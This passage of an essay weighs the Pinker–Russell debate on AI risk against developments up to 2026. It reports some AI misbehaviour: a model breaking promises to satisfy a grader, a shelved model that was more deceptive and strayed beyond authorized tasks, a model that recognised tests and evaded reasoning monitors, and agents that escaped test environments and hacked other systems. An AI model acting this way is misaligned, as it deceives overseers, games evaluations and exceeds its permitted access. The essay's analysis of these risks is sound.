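| The rules | Known from the start | Partly unknown, so the player must learn them along the way |
| Possible actions | A couple of hundred legal moves | About 600 muscles, each able to act some ten times a second |
| How far ahead to plan | A couple of hundred moves | Years, or trillions of muscle movements |

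The last figure is about right. Six hundred muscles acting ten times a second make 6,000 movements a second, or about 190 billion a year, so a six-year plan involves more than a trillion. Nobody plans at that level of detail, and Russell thought AI researchers were far from understanding how people avoid it. He called it "conceivable" that a machine could beat a general or chief executive as machines beat Go champions, but he did not go so far as to call it plausible.

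His list is more a research plan than a proof that the research will succeed. The restrictions also depend on one another. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, can look 40 or 50 moves ahead because it knows exactly what each move will do to the board. If researchers take away the known rules, they also lose the method that made the program strong. They then have to replace that method with knowledge the machine gains from experience, which brings back Pinker's point about the demon.

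Russell says nobody can foresee everything a powerful machine might do, because people react unpredictably and the world is too complicated. Pinker also argued that, if so, the machine cannot foresee everything either, and whatever makes its failures hard to predict also makes superintelligence hard to build. He complained that in the frightening scenarios the machine's plans all work flawlessly.

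Pinker is right to distrust flawless plans, but the engineers have a harder task than the machine. They have to rule out every disastrous failure, while the machine only has to do better than the people who oppose it. A Go program, for example, beats its designers even though they can't predict its moves.

Russell answered that something like superintelligence already exists, an idea he took from the computer scientist Danny Hillis. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) described governments and corporations as "semi-autonomous constructions" whose goals never exactly match what their designers intended. Russell suggested thinking of a corporation as an algorithm that maximises something like quarterly profits, with human beings as its parts. His example was the fossil fuel industry, which he said "outwitted" the people who pointed out the danger a hundred years ago.

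Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source of it, and nobody has had to pay for the damage those fuels do.

Pinker can explain the demand for oil without assuming superhuman cunning. But the industry's objective leaves out damage that nobody pays for, which was Russell's complaint. So the example supports his argument about incomplete objectives better than it supports the claim that superintelligence is already here. A corporation also makes decisions at human speed, and its employees can refuse to follow orders. Still, it shows how something without a body can get what it needs by paying people. Hillis was less gloomy than Russell about such organisations, and wrote that we could not feed ourselves without them.

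### What they expected in 2020, and what happened

Neither man thought that the AI of 2020 was close to superintelligence. Pinker said that deep learning had in some ways "already hit the wall". He gave the example of asking a digital assistant for music players without a camera and getting a long list of players with discussions of their cameras. He thought a system would have to train on 60 million other diseases and their cures before it could cure cancer. Russell observed that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one picture in a book, whereas a neural network needed thousands or millions. He said he just smiled when people told him that making deep learning systems a thousand times bigger would make them more intelligent than humans.

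Russell was "reasonably confident" that superintelligence would arrive by the end of this century, which was later than most of his colleagues expected. Pinker gave no date. He said even the best forecasters do about as well as chance when predicting more than five years ahead, and that nobody could tell whether AI would take over work such as diplomacy or testing scientific hypotheses.

By 2022 Pinker had admitted that his intuitions about what large networks could do had been wrong. He still doubted that bigger versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 would stop making the silly mistakes that critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus had caught. Aaronson, too, admitted that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution", in a comment that New Savanna quoted in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022).

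In 2022, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such mistakes. In 2023, Pinker said of ChatGPT, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) reminded Pinker that one of Marcus's puzzles was to add one trophy to two others, which GPT-4 did without trouble.

The results of 2026 are much harder to reconcile with a wall:

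- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof, which Claude and Alpöge had delivered in a language that lets a computer check every step.
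- In October an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, with no human input, as Anthropic (October 2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Many computer scientists had assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the size of the problem.
- OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.
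- Jarred Sumner (July 2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, described moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

Pinker's argument about the 60 million diseases has failed. Nobody had millions of proofs of comparable conjectures for Claude to imitate when it produced the 3-SAT result. The result also bears on Pinker's reply to Aaronson. He wrote that because the number of possible theories is exponentially large, speed alone hardly helps a scientist, and the quality of the search matters more. That may well be true, but in this case Claude did the high-quality search.

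Russell's smile looks misplaced too, although the models of 2026 are more than enlarged versions of the old ones. Developers also train them with reinforcement learning, and the Riemann proof relied on a checker built on formal logic, one of the older traditions that both men accused the field of neglecting. Russell expected machines to understand language in the 2020s, at least in a simplified sense, but he thought this would require combining deep learning with other methods. He gave his date for superintelligence as an outer limit, so it hasn't been proved wrong, but it now looks cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026), Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait than many, gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation.

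Russell's case against fixed objectives didn't depend on his doubts about deep learning. If he was wrong about scaling, there is less time to find an alternative. Pinker's claim that the pace of real-world experiments limits how fast knowledge can grow doesn't depend on those doubts either, and the results fit it fairly well. The most impressive results come from mathematics, where a computer can check an answer without running an experiment. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

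### Are today's models gadgets?

Pinker still holds the gadget view. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate, and Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). In a passage Alexander quotes from the letter, Pinker repeated that any intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others". He returned to the subject at length in November. In the satirical *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) gave Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, but deducted half a point because he took fifty pages to do so.

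Alexander replied that the abilities of AI models rise together. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. Pinker could answer as he did about the pentathlon, since more data and computing power might improve many separate skills at once. But he had pictured separate machines for separate jobs, and asked in 2022 who cares whether the best self-driving car would make a good babysitter. Claude, by contrast, is a general-purpose model that can work on both number theory and half a million lines of code.

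These abilities are very uneven, and that much of the gadget view remains true. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but the average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it is better evidence of where the weak spots are than of how common they are.

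Russell's chimpanzee example shows that uneven ability doesn't make a machine harmless, but some weaknesses matter more than others. People manage well with a poor memory for digits. Mistakes in visual perception, however, caused 73 percent of the models' wrong answers on the exam, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these mistakes than with text. A Go program doesn't have this problem because it receives the exact position of every stone.

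## Are warnings about human extinction exaggerated?

Pinker thinks warnings about human extinction are exaggerated, partly because rich countries have become very good at making technology safe. In his *Possible Minds* essay, he recalls that around 1900 Western societies put up with shocking numbers of deaths in factories, homes and vehicles. Over the next century, governments and engineers studied accident statistics and responded with regulations, safety devices and better designs. Death rates from such accidents have fallen more than 95 percent from their peaks, often 99 percent. Pinker credits a "culture of safety" and complains that people who warn about AI write as if none of this had happened.

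The figures are impressive, but they reflect learning from accidents that were common enough to count and small enough for society to survive. Nobody could learn that way from an accident that killed everyone, so engineers would have to find the fault beforehand or notice it in smaller failures.

### Pointing out what could go wrong

In IEEE Spectrum, Russell replied that when safety culture works, people point out failure modes, the ways a design can go wrong, and find ways to prevent them. With AI, he wrote, "the standard model is the failure mode." If the usual way of building AI is flawed, continuing it won't remove the flaw. He added that our advanced safety culture had also produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and runaway global warming.

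Russell was less careful in describing what Pinker had written. He said Pinker argued that it is "inappropriate to call attention to the risks of AI" because safety culture will eliminate all the serious ones. Pinker's essay makes neither claim. Pinker did call the threats of AI takeover and misaligned goals "chimerical", and he accused tech prophets of sowing panic about suitcase bombs and home-made bioweapons. A reader could fairly conclude that he thinks such warnings do more harm than good, but he was dismissing particular warnings. The paraphrase is unfair, though Russell's point about failure modes doesn't depend on it.

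On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Pinker quoted Russell's remark about bridges back to him. But AI isn't yet like bridge-building, where engineers can calculate whether a design will carry its load before they build it. Russell said that AI researchers "do not have a clue" how to show that a machine's ranking of possible futures is close enough to ours.

In his email to the blog Why Evolution Is True, Pinker had accused Russell of leaving out safeguards and then demanding them. Russell's best answer came on the podcast, where he described how nuclear engineers work. Someone asks what would happen if the molten sodium in a reactor's pipes touched the water on the turbine side. That could cause an explosion big enough to rip off the containment, so the engineers change the design. They have to picture the reactor without the safeguard to see why it needs one. Russell said that trying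 to solve the problem of control without mentioning it would be more like what the Communist Party committee did at Chernobyl, when it kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

Pinker then conceded that he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community". But he still thought that machines that flood towns or drug everyone into happiness were too far-fetched to count as ordinary failure modes. He had a point in 2020, because reactors contain sodium and water, whereas nobody had designed an all-powerful machine for curing cancer. The 2026 experiment in which a version of o3 broke its promises in order to satisfy a grader is much closer to what he was asking for, because the fault was in a real model.

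### How much can testing show?

Pinker proposes to "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell called this optimistic, because engineers cannot fully test even ordinary software. His example was Intel's Pentium chip, which went on sale with a fault in its arithmetic after billions of test calculations. The fault was in division, not multiplication as Russell said, but this doesn't affect his argument. A billion random tests have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one calculation in nine billion.

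Russell said that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have caught the Pentium error. But a proof about a chip only has to cover what happens between its inputs and outputs, while a proof about a powerful AI system would also have to cover how the world responds to the system's actions. Engineers can include the world's response in a proof only for a few very simple controllers.

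Pinker has explained why rare cases are a problem. In a June 2024 interview, which appears in The Singju Post's *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things* (2024), he said that he still couldn't read a magazine while his Tesla drove him to work. A car that copes most of the time isn't good enough, because one day a construction worker will hold up a hand-painted sign about a detour. Pinker was arguing that AI would change daily life more slowly than people expected. But cases like the hand-painted sign are also a problem for testers, who have to think of them before they can test for them.

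In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI behaved as Pinker says engineers do, testing its product and holding it back when it fell short. But it found these faults in a finished model it had hoped to release, so knowing that deception was a danger had not been enough to prevent it.

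OpenAI (November 2026) reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its later model GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month, took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. However, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Unlike a Pentium chip, a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one. The finding doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra does so, but it makes good test results weaker evidence.

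Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies. In the 2024 interview, Pinker summed up AI safety as "don't let them have access to the grid." That is sensible advice, but his remedy depends on engineers being able to test a system safely before they connect it to anything important, and these agents got out during testing.

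The escapes fell far short of a catastrophe, and the companies reported them. The AI veteran Jerry Kaplan discussed the incidents with Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, and still thinks that "doomers", people who expect AI to destroy humanity, are mistaken.

### Killer gerbils and the worry budget

Pinker also distrusts the argument, made by some people, that even a tiny risk of extinction outweighs more familiar problems. They multiply the probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake, including everyone who might be born before the sun expands. On the podcast he asked whether we should therefore take steps against the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils that will nibble everyone to death".

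Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that killer gerbils will wipe out humanity. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8, which would justify little effort at prevention. If we also count 100 million billion possible descendants, the expected loss rises to 100 million lives, even though the gerbils are no more likely than before. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed number of descendants, which anyone can increase.

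Pinker is right that this reasoning could justify almost any expense, but the case for working on AI safety doesn't need it. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, makes the case by counting only people now alive. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who had always worried more about climate change, writes that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He points out that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The weakness of this argument is that the 0.1 percent is only a supposition, and a reduction of one in a billion would save only eight lives.

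How seriously to take a warning depends on how likely the disaster is and how much anyone can do about it. Russell's reply to Pinker was about likelihood. If people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding billions of toxic killer gerbils, he said, Pinker would surely ask whether that was a good idea. Companies are building powerful AI on purpose, so comparing it to a merely imagined danger is a poor analogy. Still, Russell had left himself open to the joke in 2014 by requiring only a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster. That may be enough to justify some research, but not to determine how much.

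Pinker's practical complaint is that we are "misallocating our worry budget". He says clever people who could be working on climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or Alzheimer's disease are instead thinking up dangers that may never arise. He recalled that people in the 1970s worried about running out of petroleum, whereas the problem now is that there is too much. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), a blog post, objects that this complaint assumes what it needs to prove, because the effort is wasted only if the risk isn't serious.

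Russell said that he wasn't asking anyone to stop working on climate change. In IEEE Spectrum, he also argued that the right time to start on a problem depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long the solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start preparing. This example works well against people who say that superintelligence is too far off to worry about, but less well against Pinker, who doubts that the danger exists.

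Worry may also do psychological harm. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes a passage of *Enlightenment Now* in which Pinker complains about the "drumbeat of doom". He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looks so grim that we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love. The survey shows that the two attitudes go together, but it can't show that warnings make people selfish. In 2024, discussing American democracy, Pinker also said that people ought to worry about foreseeable risks because worrying makes those risks less likely. He could consistently deny that extinction by AI is foreseeable, but then his main objection would be to the forecast, not to the worrying.

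### Opposite lessons from nuclear power

Pinker's other fear is that alarm will lead people to give up useful technology, as many countries did with nuclear power. He said on the podcast that the Three Mile Island accident killed no one, and that at Fukushima people died in a botched evacuation. He said even Chernobyl killed only a fraction of the number of people who die every day from burning fossil fuels. He added that if other countries had built reactors as France did, they would have gone a long way towards solving climate change.

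Russell, who likes France's cheap nuclear electricity, also regrets the loss of nuclear power, but he blames the accidents. In IEEE Spectrum he wrote that the world added nuclear capacity about a tenth as fast between 1991 and 2010 as in the years just before Chernobyl. Italy gave up nuclear power in 1990, and several other European countries later announced plans to do the same. Pinker can blame Chernobyl on "Soviet bungling", but Russell pointed out that nobody could call the Japanese industry unsophisticated or careless about safety.

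These accounts are more compatible than either man allowed. Accidents frightened people, who then turned against reactors. Pinker thinks they overreacted, and he may well be right, but an industry can't count on the public to stay calm after an accident. Anyone who wants the benefits of AI therefore has a reason to prevent an AI disaster like Chernobyl, even if the public would exaggerate its importance.

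Nuclear power is also an odd example for Pinker to use, since he was arguing against speculation about hypothetical disasters, and the disasters that hurt nuclear power had happened. Genetically modified crops, which he also mentioned, suit his argument better. In his view, governments overregulated or banned them out of "worst-case fears" and lost the chance to grow more nutritious food with less water and pesticide.

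### What odds does each man give?

Russell sounded much like Pinker when he went into "forecast mode" on the podcast. He did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He expected early warnings. After that, either researchers would find a way to make AI provably safe, or they would fail to work out how to prevent a disaster and people would probably put strong restrictions on further development. He compared himself and Pinker to two people who both expect sunshine tomorrow but disagree about how to make sure of it.

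Russell still wanted the work done because his forecast assumed that people would do it. Suppose the risk is 20 percent if everyone ignores the problem and 2 percent if researchers take it seriously. A forecaster who expects them to will say about 2 percent. If the researchers hear this and stop working on the problem, the risk goes back up to 20 percent.

Russell's public statements have become more urgent since then. In May 2023, he signed the same one-sentence statement as Hinton, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). Pinker had named both as more deserving of attention. The statement gives no probability, so Russell could have signed it without changing his mind. In October 2025, he went further and signed a call to prohibit the development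 of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. In June 2026, he warned that humanity was losing control of the technology, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026).

None of these statements includes a number, so it is hard to say how far his estimate has moved. His optimism in 2020 depended on people heeding early warnings, and his statement that humanity is losing control suggests he now has less faith that they will.

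Pinker's position has hardly changed. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (March 2023) carried his complaint that discussions of the threat were "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and "real AI". He wrote that people start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. In the 2024 interview he granted that AI will certainly do some harm, as all technologies do, but said the doomers had not made a good case. He thought preventing an accidental or impulsive nuclear war should come first.

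In the same interview, while discussing conspiracy theories, he said that long chains of assumptions bother him because every detail added to a story makes it more convincing but less likely. If a disaster requires five steps, and each has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. If each step has a 90 percent chance, the total is 59 percent. A long chain is therefore a reason to examine each step, but its length alone doesn't show that the conclusion is improbable.

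In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026) describes the resignation in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but worries more about people using AI to hurt one another. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similar disaster, with no ten-year limit. In his open letter later in September 2026, Pinker stood by his claim that most of the doomers' scenarios are "preposterous".

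*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, November 2026) begins with a warning from "AI 2027", a forecast that Scott Alexander helped to write. In it, an AI system releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and drones hunt down the survivors. A story this detailed is very unlikely to come true exactly as written. But Alexander's own estimate of the chance of extinction, between one in five and one in three, covers every way in which AI might wipe us out, so the weakness of one story doesn't refute it. Pinker remarks that this estimate makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison shows how large Alexander's estimate is, but it gives no reason to think the estimate is wrong.

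Pinker raised a better question about such figures on 27 November with Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, when he asked where these precise-sounding odds come from. They come from judgment, since there is no record of past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. But low estimates come from judgment too. In 2020 Pinker spoke of "potentially infinitesimal risks" without explaining how he knew they were so small, and the comparison with killer gerbils fails unless they are.
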